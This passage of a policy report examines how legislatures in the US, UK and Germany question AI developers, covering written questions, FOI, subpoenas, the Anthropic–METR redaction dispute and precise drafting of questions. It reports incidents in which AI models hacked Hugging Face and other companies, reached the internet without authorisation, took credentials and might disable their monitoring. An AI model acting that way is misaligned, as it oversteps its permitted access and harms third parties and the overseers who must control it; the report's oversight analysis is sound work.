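Some members complained to the inquiry that their questions never reached a department. Under *Erskine May*, members are responsible for the accuracy of any facts in a question, and a newspaper report is not a sufficient basis. Burghart objected that ministers' aides brief newspapers anonymously, and clerks then ask members for a firmer basis for questions about the story. He added that the House of Lords is more permissive, so his colleagues there often get answers to questions he cannot table.

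Clerks do not accept that they block questions. When they see a problem with a question, they "card" it, meaning they invite the member to discuss it. Nick Beech, Bhatti's colleague, said that clerks historically carded 25 per cent of questions, then 15 per cent in the 2024–26 session and 6 per cent in the next. The clerks' own letters give 12.5 per cent for the 2019–24 parliament, so the "historical" figure may describe an earlier period. Beech said that the rules had not changed, and that his team had chosen to apply them more lightly as the number of questions grew.

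The factual basis rule is especially inconvenient for questions about frontier AI, because early news of a failure often comes from unnamed employees. Legislators can often avoid the problem by rewording the question. "Why did the institute ignore warnings about model X?" assumes that there were warnings, so the clerks would ask for proof. A legislator could instead ask "whether the institute received any warnings about model X before its release". Beech said that his office uses "whether" in this way, though it still asks for a basis when a question implies wrongdoing.

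If a department declines to answer on a subject, most commonly for reasons of national security, the clerks will not accept further questions to it on that subject. This block lapses at the end of the parliamentary session, and members can still question other departments. Bhatti said that departments sometimes do not understand that their answers have this effect, and that clerks often have to infer from the wording of a reply whether a block exists.

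A broad first question can therefore block narrower ones later. If a member asks for "all results of security testing on frontier models" and the minister refuses on security grounds, the clerks may reject a colleague's question asking only for the date of one test. Members interested in AI can reduce this risk by agreeing on who asks first and starting with the narrowest question.

The Procedure Committee concluded that members should use written questions to get information they cannot easily find elsewhere or to press for action, and that in return they are entitled to full and helpful answers. It recommended a public dashboard of departments' performance, updated monthly, and a limit on questions during recesses of 20 for a recess of up to a week and 10 for each further week. In November the government backed these plans and promised a House motion to endorse them. Obese-Jecty accused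 ministers of "hiding from parliamentary scrutiny". But the limit for the summer of 2026 would have been 70 questions, which is ample for a member investigating one incident. A printing day in the middle of the recess would have been more useful to that member than an unlimited allowance.

### Freedom of information requests

FOI covers more than 48,000 public authorities, including councils, police forces and hospitals, while written questions reach only government departments and their agencies. An FOI request can produce a whole document where a written answer might give an extract. But authorities only have to provide information they already hold, while officials answering a written question can do some new analysis.

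Government guidance tells departments not to withhold from a member anything they would release under FOI, but they sometimes do. Burghart told the committee that the opposition had asked unsuccessfully for about five months how the government had spent a Downing Street refurbishment budget, then obtained the details through an FOI request. He objected most to replies such as "no plans to publish", which give no public-interest reason for refusing. Campbell admitted that there had been inconsistencies and said there should be none. He attributed these to departments running two separate systems with different deadlines, so officials answering an FOI request may have longer to look. mySociety also notes that a short deadline can lead a department to say wrongly that it does not hold a document.

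The right of appeal may matter more than the extra time. Someone whose FOI request is refused can ask for an internal review, which changes the decision in 20 to 30 per cent of central government cases. They can then complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, whose office upholds about 55 per cent of complaints at least in part. People presumably appeal when they think they have a good case, so the share of all refusals that are wrong is probably lower. Still, departments misjudge many contested cases, and a member whose written question is refused has no outside body to correct the mistake.

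An appeal can take so long that the answer is no longer useful. Warren Seddon, who oversees FOI at the commissioner's office, said in May that a typical complaint waited eight months before anyone started work on it, and he expected the wait to reach about 16 months by the end of the financial year. The original request and the internal review add a month each, so a member could wait a year and a half before a caseworker opened the file. By then a developer would probably have replaced the model in question. Worthy estimated that MPs make only 1 to 5 per cent of FOI requests, partly because they usually need information sooner.

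Like parliamentary questions, FOI does not apply directly to AI developers, because they are not public authorities. An FOI request can obtain a company's test report only if a public authority holds a copy, and even then the authority may refuse on commercial grounds. However, Seddon pointed out that Britain's Environmental Information Regulations, which work much like FOI, apply to private utility companies in some circumstances. Parliament would have to create similar rules for AI before members had a right to request a developer's records.

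### Three questions about one model

Suppose a developer has just released model X, and a member wants to know whether the government tested it, what the test found and why the developer went ahead.

A written question for a named day suits "Has the government tested model X?" because the question is specific, concerns something the government has or hasn't done, and can be answered in a sentence. If the member tables it on a Monday, the answer is due on Thursday. The member should name the exact version of the model so that the department cannot answer about a different one. If the minister declines to comment, an oral question is a good next step, because the minister would find it awkward to explain in the chamber why ministers could confirm early access to Mythos and Fable but not to this model.

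A member who wants to know what a test found should seek the full report, because a written answer would probably reduce it to a sentence or two. The member should make an FOI request for the report on the day the minister confirms that a test took place. Officials may well withhold some or all of it, but the request costs nothing, and making it early allows an earlier appeal. Meanwhile the member's committee can ask the institute for the report, in private if necessary, and could have the findings within weeks. If only the developer ran tests and the government has no copy of the results, the committee will have to ask the developer.

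Members need a hearing to ask "Why was it released?", because the developer made the decision. A minister could say only whether the government knew of any concerns and passed them on, and the member can find that out beforehand with another written question. The company's reasons may not exist in any single document, and its first explanation will probably be general, so members need to follow up at once. They should ask for a witness who took part in the decision, and hold the hearing after the first two answers have arrived. If the developer refuses to send that person, the committee has to rely on whatever legal powers it has to compel a witness.

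## Compelling witnesses and documents

A committee that wants evidence from an unwilling respondent normally starts by asking for it. If that fails, it can issue a formal order to testify or produce documents, which Americans call a subpoena. Defying a lawful order is contempt, and some authority then has to decide whether to punish it. But the committee's majority may not want to issue an order, the respondent may live abroad or have a legal ground for refusing, and the authority may decline to punish contempt.

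Most committees never need to do more than ask. The Congressional Research Service describes informal contacts and voluntary compliance as the "unseen but predominant" part of congressional investigations. Garvey (2021) adds in *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Authorities* that committees can usually get what they want from the executive by asking, or by issuing a subpoena without trying to enforce it. The prospect of punishment still affects these negotiations. During one investigation in the 1990s, the White House handed over disputed papers about its travel office on the day the House was due to vote on holding the president's counsel in contempt.

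### What an American committee can demand

The House and Senate have each given their committees the power to issue subpoenas. Individual members can investigate, hold unofficial hearings and publish what they find, but they cannot compel anyone to cooperate. The majority party holds the chair and most of the seats on nearly every committee, so in practice it controls subpoenas. Some chairs can issue a subpoena alone, while others need a committee vote or the consent of the senior minority member. The minority can occasionally win such a vote. In July 2025, three Republicans on a House subcommittee joined the Democrats in voting to subpoena the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein.

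The Supreme Court lets committees ask about almost anything on which Congress could legislate. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), senators were investigating why the attorney general had failed to prosecute people involved in a corruption scandal, and they wanted testimony from his brother, a private citizen. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed a lower court that thought the Senate was really putting the attorney general on trial. Congress could pass laws about the Justice Department, so the Court presumed that senators wanted the information to help them legislate. Congress could also pass laws about testing AI models, so a committee should have little trouble justifying questions about how a developer tests them.

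*Watkins v. United States* (1957) limited the questions that a committee can compel witnesses to answer. John Watkins, a union organiser, had answered a House committee's questions about himself but refused to name people he believed had left the Communist Party. The Court overturned his conviction for contempt because the committee had not made clear how its questions related to its subject. A chair can deal with this problem by defining the subject in an opening statement. The Court also held that Congress has no general power to expose people's private affairs.

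*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) concerned House committees' subpoenas to President Trump's banks and accountants for his personal financial records. The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena was broader than necessary, how good the evidence of a legislative purpose was, and how much the subpoena would burden the president. The Congressional Research Service reads these tests as specific to presidents, so an AI developer probably could not rely on them. But the Court also repeated that Congress may not use subpoenas for law enforcement. A senator who said a subpoena's aim was to prove OpenAI guilty of a crime would give the company's lawyers an argument, though probably a weak one, since courts rarely look into members' motives.

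Committees can also lose on narrower grounds. In 1953 the Court threw out a contempt conviction because the committee had authority to investigate lobbying, not the witness's efforts to influence public opinion. In 1963 it overturned another because the committee had broken its own rules by not properly considering a witness's request for a private session. AI developers will often want to discuss security weaknesses in private, and a committee that ignores a request to do so may have more trouble enforcing its subpoena.

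An individual witness can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. Companies have no such right and cannot withhold records on that ground. Congress does not accept commercial secrecy as a legal ground for defying a subpoena either, although committees often agree to keep trade secrets confidential. The president can claim executive privilege to keep some internal communications secret. This could stop a committee from getting a federal agency's assessment of a model, but a developer cannot claim the privilege for its own test results.

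### Punishing contempt of Congress

Congress normally relies on an 1857 statute that makes defying a subpoena a crime, punishable by a fine and up to a year in prison. A committee reports a refusal to its chamber, which votes on whether to refer the case to a federal prosecutor. The statute describes bringing the case before a grand jury as the prosecutor's duty, but the executive branch has repeatedly insisted that it can choose whether to do so. The Justice Department will not prosecute an official for contempt when the president has claimed executive privilege, according to the Congressional Research Service.

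Private citizens face a greater risk of punishment, but as Garvey points out, a conviction punishes the witness without necessarily producing the information. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, served four months in prison in 2024 for defying a subpoena from the House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol, and the committee never got his testimony.

A chamber can instead ask a federal court to order compliance. A witness who defies the order may face penalties until he complies. A statute lets the Senate bring such suits, but not against officials who assert a governmental privilege. The House has no equivalent statute and authorises its suits by resolution.

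The main problem with going to court is delay. In 2007 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Harriet Miers, a former White House counsel, over the dismissal of federal prosecutors. A judge ruled in the committee's favour in 2008, but the two sides did not settle until March 2009, after President Bush had left office. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* concludes that civil suits against executive officials can be inadequate because a final ruling takes so long. House subpoenas also lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so a respondent may be able to avoid complying by waiting.

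Private companies are easier to compel than the executive branch because they can't claim executive privilege. In October 2015, senators subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified-advertising website, for records of how it screened adverts for sex trafficking. He refused, the Senate voted 96–0 to sue, and in August 2016 a judge ordered him to comply. Even this fairly successful case took ten months to reach a ruling, but records of an AI incident would still be useful after that long.

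Finally, either chamber can send its own officers to detain a witness. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice* (2003) describes this "inherent power" as still available, but neither chamber has used it since 1935. Garvey (2019) discusses reviving it, along with faster court procedures, an independent office to prosecute contempt, and automatic penalties such as withholding an agency's money. Most of these ideas are aimed at executive officials. Losing federal funds would worry a developer only if it had large government contracts.

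### Perjury and false statements

Lying to Congress under oath is perjury, which carries up to five years in prison. A separate law on false statements carries the same maximum sentence and requires no oath. It covers both written and spoken answers if they are part of an investigation under a committee's authority. Michael Cohen, Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to making false statements in a letter to two congressional committees.

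An oath therefore adds less legal risk than it appears to. It matters more whether the questions come from a committee. The false-statements law covers an unsworn witness at an official hearing, but probably not a developer that misleads an individual member in a letter. Under either law, prosecutors must show that the witness knew the statement was false, which is difficult when a chief executive can say he relied on his staff. The Justice Department also decides whether to bring the case.

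### American requests to AI executives

On 10 August 2026, House Democrats led by Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, asked Speaker Mike Johnson for public hearings on the summer's AI security incidents. They wanted the chief executives of the largest AI companies to testify under oath about what caused the incidents, whether negligence contributed, and what rules would prevent a repeat. Members of the minority could not call a hearing or subpoena anyone, so they needed Johnson or a Republican chair to agree (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). Johnson favoured light regulation, and had described a June meeting with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as very good.

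Casar and his colleagues also wrote directly to OpenAI and Anthropic. They asked Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had hacked other companies without its knowledge (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Anthropic replied by the deadline and disclosed that the earliest incident had happened in April and gone unnoticed for about three months, but it did not release its logs. Casar (2026) complained on 2 September that it had also failed to state how often its models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year, or which internal systems a compromised model could reach. He asked for full answers by 15 September.

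Anthropic responded roughly as one would expect to a request that nobody can enforce. It gave the members some unflattering facts that it could have withheld, but not the records they needed to check its account. The company had assured Casar that its production safeguards would have prevented the three incidents, and he replied that no outsider could evaluate this without the logs. He could not get them unless Anthropic changed its mind or Republicans helped him.

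Hawley, the Republican senator investigating OpenAI, was in a stronger position because his party controlled the Senate. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer his written questions, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that he also invited Altman to a 30 September hearing of the subcommittee he chairs, and that he said Altman had declined. The hearing went ahead with researchers, a law professor and a cybersecurity executive, who described much of the incident without Altman.

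Altman was evidently willing to discuss the breach in other settings. The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026) describes meetings in July. Liu gives no reason for Altman's refusal in September. One plausible reason is legal risk. Anything he said in public could help someone suing OpenAI, and an advocacy group sued the company over the breach the day before the hearing. Hawley had also scheduled the hearing a day before OpenAI's written answers were due, so senators might have spent much of their time with Altman on facts the company was about to provide.

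It is not publicly known whether Hawley subpoenaed Altman after the refusal. No subpoena was announced, but committees can issue one without announcing it. If Hawley did issue one, Altman would probably appear. In November 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the heads of X, Snap and Discord for a hearing on child safety after they had resisted invitations. X and Discord would not let their lawyers accept the subpoenas, so the committee asked US marshals to deliver them. All three executives testified in January 2024.

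OpenAI could still contest a subpoena. Hawley's subcommittee is responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, and the company might argue that an AI developer's testing falls outside those areas. The parent committee has much broader jurisdiction and could remove most of the doubt by issuing the subpoena itself. Senators would then need to decide what they wanted from Altman. He could explain the company's priorities and who was accountable for them, but staff who saw the June alert would know more about why the evaluation continued.

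### British committees and people abroad

The House of Commons gives its select committees the power to "send for persons, papers and records". A committee can turn an invitation into an order by majority vote, and the Serjeant at Arms, an officer of the House, can deliver it. Committees cannot order members of either House to attend, so ministers do so by convention. Committees also cannot normally order a government department to hand over papers. The full House can demand them, but a government with a majority can usually defeat the motion.

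Committees cannot punish anyone who disobeys and can only report the matter to the House of Commons, which last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned a non-member in 1880. Few people think the House could safely do either now, because a court might find the procedure unfair, which leaves a formal reprimand. In 2018 Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, refused to give evidence to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee about false news. The House ordered him to agree to appear, he still refused, and in April 2019 it admonished him for contempt. He became the Prime Minister's most senior adviser less than four months later.

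In 2021 the Committee of Privileges, which examines alleged contempts, proposed making it a crime to ignore a committee's summons without a reasonable excuse, but the proposal went no further in that parliament. The main penalty for refusing in Britain is therefore still bad publicity, which companies fear more than Cummings did.

A witness abroad has even less to fear from refusing to appear. In March 2018 the same committee invited Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, to explain how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of the site's users. He sent his chief technology officer instead. Damian Collins, the committee's chair, warned that it would formally summon Zuckerberg the next time he entered the UK. Zuckerberg testified to Congress and met leaders of the European Parliament that spring, but he never came to Westminster. In November, Collins invited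 members of eight other countries' parliaments to question Facebook alongside his committee. They posed for photographs with an empty chair, and a Facebook vice-president answered in Zuckerberg's place.

The committee had more success with Ted Kramer, who visited London in November 2018. Kramer ran Six4Three, an American software company that was suing Facebook in California, and had copies of internal Facebook documents that the court there had sealed. When Collins learned of the visit, he sent the Serjeant at Arms to Kramer's hotel with an order to produce the documents. Officials brought Kramer to Parliament and warned him that he risked a fine and imprisonment, and he handed them over. Collins published about 250 pages in December, despite the California court's order. Facebook could not ask a British court to stop him because parliamentary privilege protects Parliament's proceedings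 from the courts.

Kramer was carrying the papers and had little time to get advice, so the seizure is a poor model for routine oversight. It does show that a committee's power over a person depends on where they are, not on their nationality or where their company has its headquarters. A committee therefore has some power over frontier developers with staff in Britain. It could order an executive there to attend, but she might truthfully say that the test records are in California and that she has no access to them.

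The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee did not need an order for its October hearing. It published its invitations three weeks beforehand, so any refusal would have been public.

### The duty to answer and minority rights in Germany

In Germany, a court can decide whether a government's refusal to answer was lawful. In 2010, Green members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, asked the government about the state-owned railway Deutsche Bahn and about its supervision of banks. Ministers refused to answer some questions and answered others only in part, often citing confidentiality. In November 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government had violated the rights of the members and of the Bundestag.

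The Court held that the government must in principle answer questions on anything within its responsibility, including a company it wholly owns. Contracts or ordinary confidentiality rules are not enough to justify a refusal. The government may withhold an answer to protect the basic rights of third parties, the security and welfare of the state, or its own internal deliberations, but it must explain why that ground applies. A British minister who declines to give a "running commentary" on models under test does not have to meet any comparable standard.

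This duty binds only the government. A private AI developer would not have to answer the Bundestag's questions, and basic rights would give its business secrets some protection. But if a German agency had tested a model, the government could not refuse to answer questions about the test simply by citing a confidentiality agreement with the developer. It would have to weigh the developer's interests against the Bundestag's and consider whether members could see the information under the Bundestag's secrecy rules.

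Parliamentary minorities in Germany also have investigative rights that Casar lacks. The Bundestag must set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one, and the committee must generally take evidence that a quarter of its own members request. Witnesses who refuse to testify without a legal ground face fines of up to €10,000, and a judge can detain them for up to six months. But after the 2025 election, the Greens and the Left together had 149 of 630 seats, nine short of the number required to demand an inquiry, so they would have needed support from the far-right AfD or from members of the governing parties.

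| | US Congress | UK House of Commons | German Bundestag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can force an order | A committee's majority or its chair | A committee's majority | A quarter of the members of a committee of inquiry |
| Who controls the penalty | The Justice Department, the courts or the chamber | The House | The committee for fines, a judge for detention |
| Realistic penalty | Prosecution or a court order | A reprimand and bad publicity | A fine, possibly detention |
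| Main weakness with frontier AI | The majority may protect the company | The decision-makers and records are mostly abroad | The decision-makers and records are mostly abroad |

### The dispute over Anthropic's unredacted report

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It published its report on 5 November, after Anthropic had removed parts of it. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the omissions included signs of progress in algorithms, an analysis of what might slow development, and projections of how future models would perform. METR said the removed material included much of the evidence it had found most informative. Their agreement let Anthropic remove non-public information, and let METR warn readers about the omissions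 and explain how much they mattered.

On 27 November, Byrne wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland. According to Faisal, Byrne asked for the full report, or for the missing material in some other form, and for the basis of each redaction. He set a deadline of 4 December.

White (2026) replied the same day that the removed information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers, so Anthropic could not give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing material. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. She also described the findings as serious and said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

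Byrne (2026) wrote back within hours. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He said that members needed evidence to judge the risks to the country, and that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by Friday 11 December. On 5 December, Anthropic still had six days to respond.

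Anthropic's objection to publication is reasonable. If the missing pages would help rivals build more capable models faster, publishing them would speed up the race that worries the committee. Byrne overlooked this in the remark about competition, since a company that cared only about safety might withhold the same pages. But Byrne had asked for the basis of each redaction, and White gave a single reason for all of them. A projection of future performance is less obviously useful to a rival than a description of a new algorithm, and it is among the things a legislature most needs to decide how quickly to act.

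Disclosing the material to the committee in confidence would answer White's objection as she stated it, because the committee does not develop AI. Anthropic has also shown sensitive material to outsiders before. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports and commented on the redactions planned for the public version. If Anthropic refuses again, it will have to explain why it can't show members of Parliament what it has shown METR's staff.

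Anthropic might answer that a parliamentary committee is less able than METR to keep information confidential. METR signed an agreement that Anthropic could presumably enforce in court. A committee cannot make an equally binding promise, because privilege protects its decision to publish, and Collins published the Facebook papers against their owner's wishes. Eleven members and their staff would also be harder to keep quiet than a small team of evaluators. But the House can punish a member who leaks a committee's papers, and Facebook had never agreed to provide anything. The Brexit committee is a better comparison. In 2017 it received confidential government studies of the British economy, and when it published them, it left out the sections that reported what businesses had said. The Freedom of Information Act also exempts information where parliamentary privilege requires it, so a rival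 could not obtain the report by requesting it from the House.

The risk of a leak seems to justify strict conditions more than a complete refusal. Byrne could propose them before the deadline. A few members and a technical adviser could read the report at Anthropic's London office, without copying it, after the committee had formally resolved not to publish its contents. The adviser would be essential because most members could not tell from the report alone whether METR's analysis was sound. The committee could then tell the House whether the withheld evidence supported the published conclusions, though the public would have to trust the committee's judgment.

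The committee could also approach METR, which wrote the report and presumably still has the unredacted version. METR probably cannot hand it over without breaking its agreement with Anthropic, but it can explain how much the omissions matter. Even if Anthropic released nothing more, members would get useful answers by asking METR which of its conclusions readers should trust less without the missing evidence, and whether it thought each redaction was necessary.

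If negotiation fails, the committee could vote to order White to attend and to produce the report. Byrne's two requests, as far as their terms are known, only invited cooperation. White might reply that she does not have the document, and the worst formal penalty would be a reprimand. The order would still put some pressure on Anthropic, which values its work with the British government and would not want the House to debate whether it was in contempt. But the company might then send less to Parliament voluntarily, and the committee would have used its strongest power without getting the report. The committee should therefore try to arrange a supervised reading of the report first.

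A congressional committee would be far better able to enforce its demands, since Anthropic is headquartered in San Francisco and could not cite commercial secrecy as a legal defence. Byrne cannot start that process, but he could ask American legislators to seek the same report, as Collins once asked other parliaments to join him in questioning Facebook.

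## Technical staff and the drafting of questions about AI

A legislature can make little use of its powers to compel evidence if it does not know what to ask for. Knowing what to ask for is harder with frontier AI than with most subjects because words like "model", "test" and "release" each have several meanings. A respondent can pick the meaning that suits it without lying, and the questioner may never notice.

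In August 2026 House Democrats asked OpenAI when it first learned of the Hugging Face incident. The timeline that Stanciuc takes from OpenAI's own report supports several defensible answers. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet, but did not understand the implications. The alert of 27 June followed and, according to Casar (2026), another on 5 July. The security team noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Either "May" or "20 July" would therefore be a true answer. To get the whole sequence, a member would have to ask when any employee or automated monitor first recorded each behaviour and, separately, when somebody linked it to Hugging Face.

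### What a question has to pin down

A developer usually has many versions of a model, with different safety training, tools and permissions. In August it was unclear from public reports whether two different models or two versions of the same model had attacked Hugging Face. In the letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), members asked OpenAI to identify each model by name and version. They also asked whether the models had the same safety training as the public ones or were "helpful-only", meaning trained to comply with requests that a public model would refuse. This difference matters because an assurance about the public version provides little information about a helpful-only copy.

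The question also has to cover models that only the developer uses. The main attacker was IM1, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a question about "deployed" or "released" models would have missed it. The EU's AI Act may have the same gap. It requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that it is unsettled whether the duty applies here, because OpenAI says it never placed the model on the market.

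A member who asks for a test's result but not its conditions cannot tell whether the result applies to the model that the public will use. In his September statement, Narayan acknowledged that operators had deliberately reduced safeguards in some of the summer's tests, set some tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and told some models that they were in a simulation. The AI Security Institute had intentionally given its agents internet access.

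Questions also need to cover the threshold, the test result at which a developer has promised to act. According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI acknowledged in February 2026 that it lacked robust tests for long-range autonomy, roughly a model's ability to pursue a goal for a long time unsupervised. That month it released a model that it rated high-risk for cybersecurity, but left out some safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) because, it said, the model lacked long-range autonomy. If a member had asked whether the model met the threshold for those safeguards, OpenAI could have sincerely answered "no" based on tests it considered inadequate. The member needs to know which test the company used, what score would have triggered the safeguards, and who set that score and when.

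"Incident" is probably the easiest word to exploit. One of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's possible questions for its October hearing counted "deceptive behaviour" as a serious safety incident, which could cover thousands of events or none, depending on who classifies them. The House Democrats instead listed actions that should show up in logs, such as a model using a system it had no permission to access, obtaining credentials it had not been issued, or disabling its monitoring. British members have no official definition to use, since the first of the ten gaps in the committee's November report is the lack of definitions of harm and acceptable risk.

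These made-up exchanges show how little a true answer can give away:

| Question | True answer | What the answer leaves out | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the government tested this model? | Yes | It tested an earlier version, after release | The version, and the dates of the test and the release |
| Do you monitor your deployed models? | Yes | Nobody monitors the internal research models | Separate answers for training, testing, internal use and public use |
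| Did the model pass its safety tests? | Yes | The company set the pass mark after seeing the scores | The pass mark and the date the company set it |
| Have you had any serious incidents? | No | The company counts only events that harmed customers | A count of listed actions between two dates |
| Have you paused training? | Yes | It paused one model | Each model, with the dates it paused and restarted |

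The last row resembles a real case. Sam Altman said on a podcast in July that OpenAI had "paused training", and the House Democrats had to ask whether he meant every model or only the prototype.

Ministers' answers can be just as vague. In February 2026 a British member asked how the science department defined AI "loss of control". The answer on Parallel Parliament opens with the observation that many experts take the possibility seriously, instead of with a definition. Members often ask what assessment a minister has made of an issue, which the minister can answer with a general account of policy. In April a member used this form to ask about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. The reply, also on Parallel Parliament, began by describing AI as "a general-purpose technology" best regulated at the point of use. Six months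 earlier the same minister had begun his answer to a different question with almost the same sentence.

Even words like "letter" and "last week" can limit what a denial covers. In September, Narayan told Byrne only that he "did not send a letter" about AI regulation to cabinet colleagues "last week". Read literally, his denial does not rule out an email, a paper for a cabinet committee, or a letter sent the week before. He may not have meant to leave these possibilities open, but Byrne would have to write again to find out.

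### Where legislatures get technical help

Few legislators could draft precise questions about model testing without help. The best-known attempt to give them their own experts was the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 and placed under a board of six Democrats and six Republicans. In 1984 OTA published a paper on President Reagan's plan for space-based defences against nuclear missiles, which concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect defence was too remote to guide policy. The Defense Department demanded that OTA withdraw the paper. OTA asked outside experts to review it and then stood by it, so committees had a technical account of the programme that was independent of the people running it.

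By 1995 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had 143 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million, equivalent to more than $45 million today. The new Republican majority closed it that September to cut Congress's own spending. Critics also complained that it duplicated other agencies' work and was too slow. Slowness would be a serious problem with AI, because OTA's major assessments often took more than a year and a developer may replace a model sooner than that.

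Congress never repealed OTA's founding law, so it could reopen the office simply by funding it. In 2019 House appropriators approved $6 million for this, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. That same year, the National Academy of Public Administration, which studied the question for Congress, recommended expanding Congress's existing agencies instead.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, set up a science and technology assessment team in 2019. The team started with 49 people and more than doubled over the next few years. GAO has a legal right to see federal agencies' records, so it could help a committee check how an agency had tested a model, but it has no general right to see a private developer's logs.

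The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is much smaller and serves both Houses. It is best known for its four-page briefings, and it takes on doctoral students for placements of about three months. The House of Commons Library also briefs members. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), the Library's introduction to the subject, came out on 12 October, the day before the companies appeared at the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's hearing. Briefings like these help members understand a debate, but to question a company about a particular test, members need someone who can read the evaluation report that week and notice what is missing.

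Legislatures mostly borrow technical experts. Commons committees can appoint specialist advisers, usually academics who work on an inquiry for a few days at a time. TechCongress and similar fellowship programmes place technologists in US congressional offices, typically for a year. Staff can also use an AI model to help draft questions, although the best models come from the companies the legislature is questioning.

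One objection to borrowed experts is that many come from the industry, hope to work in it, or depend on its money. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies were helping to fund fellows who worked on AI in Congress. People also move from government to industry. Matt Clifford, who had advised the British Prime Minister on AI, was chairing ARIA, a public body that funds ambitious research, when he took a job with Anthropic in 2026. He at first intended to keep the ARIA post. In her letter to Narayan of 4 September, which the House of Commons published, Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford resigned two days later.

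A committee that refused to hire anyone with ties to the industry would exclude many of the people who have tested frontier models. It could instead borrow the conditions that McDonald (2026), the science minister, described for Clifford's last weeks as chair of ARIA. Clifford had to stay out of decisions that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic and could not use what he learned as chair to help the company. ARIA also had to report to the department every fortnight. Such rules could be awkward if a committee's only adviser used to work for Anthropic, because the members would have to draft questions about the company alone. Two advisers from rival companies, with an academic to settle their disagreements, would probably serve the committee better.

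There is little direct evidence that technical help gets legislators better answers. OTA's history suggests that in-house experts can challenge an official claim, but we can't know what would have happened in the 1980s without them. The letters that legislators sent in the summer of 2026 offer a rough comparison, though the senders differed in their powers as well as their expertise.

### Three sets of questions about the Hugging Face incident

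| | House Democrats | Senator Hawley | Commons science committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of letter | 10 August | 9 September | 4 September |
| Recipient | OpenAI | OpenAI | The minister for AI |
| Questions | 23, with 33 lettered parts | 16, plus requests for documents | Four points on AI safety, four on ARIA |
| Deadline | 24 August | 1 October | 18 September |
| Known reply | Partial, dated 31 August | None published | On ARIA only |

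The House Democrats asked the most technical of the three sets of questions. They also requested the task prompt and scoring incentives that OpenAI had given the models, and the models' reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working through a task. The drafters evidently knew how developers run evaluations. Their shrewdest question was the last, in which members asked what OpenAI still did not know about the incident. A company may be reluctant to answer "nothing", since someone could later prove it wrong.

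Other questions are weaker. Members asked how many times the models, or others "in the same model family", had reached the open internet without authorisation, but gave no dates and did not define a family. They also asked OpenAI to promise guardrails that would "guarantee" it would not happen again. No careful company could promise that, so any such promise would be worthless.

OpenAI answered a week late. It referred members to its conference presentation, its blog post and other organisations' reports on the incident, according to Casar, and did not release the logs. The Next Web reports that the company also told members it was building automated shutdown capabilities. At the time, alerts went to staff, who would pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

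Casar replied with a list of nine points that he considered unanswered. Eight concern facts or records, including how OpenAI had classified the models under its safety framework, how often its models had acted outside their authorised boundaries in the past year, and what happened to the credentials and data they took. The ninth is the request for a guarantee. The list is Casar's own assessment of the reply, but one of his examples supports it. OpenAI mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but, according to Casar, did not describe or count them.

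Good drafting let the House Democrats show exactly what OpenAI's reply left out, although as members of the minority they could not compel the company to provide it. If they had asked OpenAI to "explain what happened", the links it sent might have passed for a full reply. A committee with subpoena power could adopt most of Casar's list unchanged.

Josh Hawley, who does chair a subcommittee, put more weight on documents. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that he asked for a wide range of records on the incident and on OpenAI's policies and procedures, and complained that the company had "redacted many important details" in its technical report. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that he also sought internal communications and the reasoning behind executives' decisions. Messages that staff sent at the time are better evidence of why they let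 the evaluation continue than an explanation that lawyers approve months later. But they take longer to read, and a subcommittee needs technical staff to know which ones matter. OpenAI does not appear to have published its answers, though it may have sent Hawley some privately.

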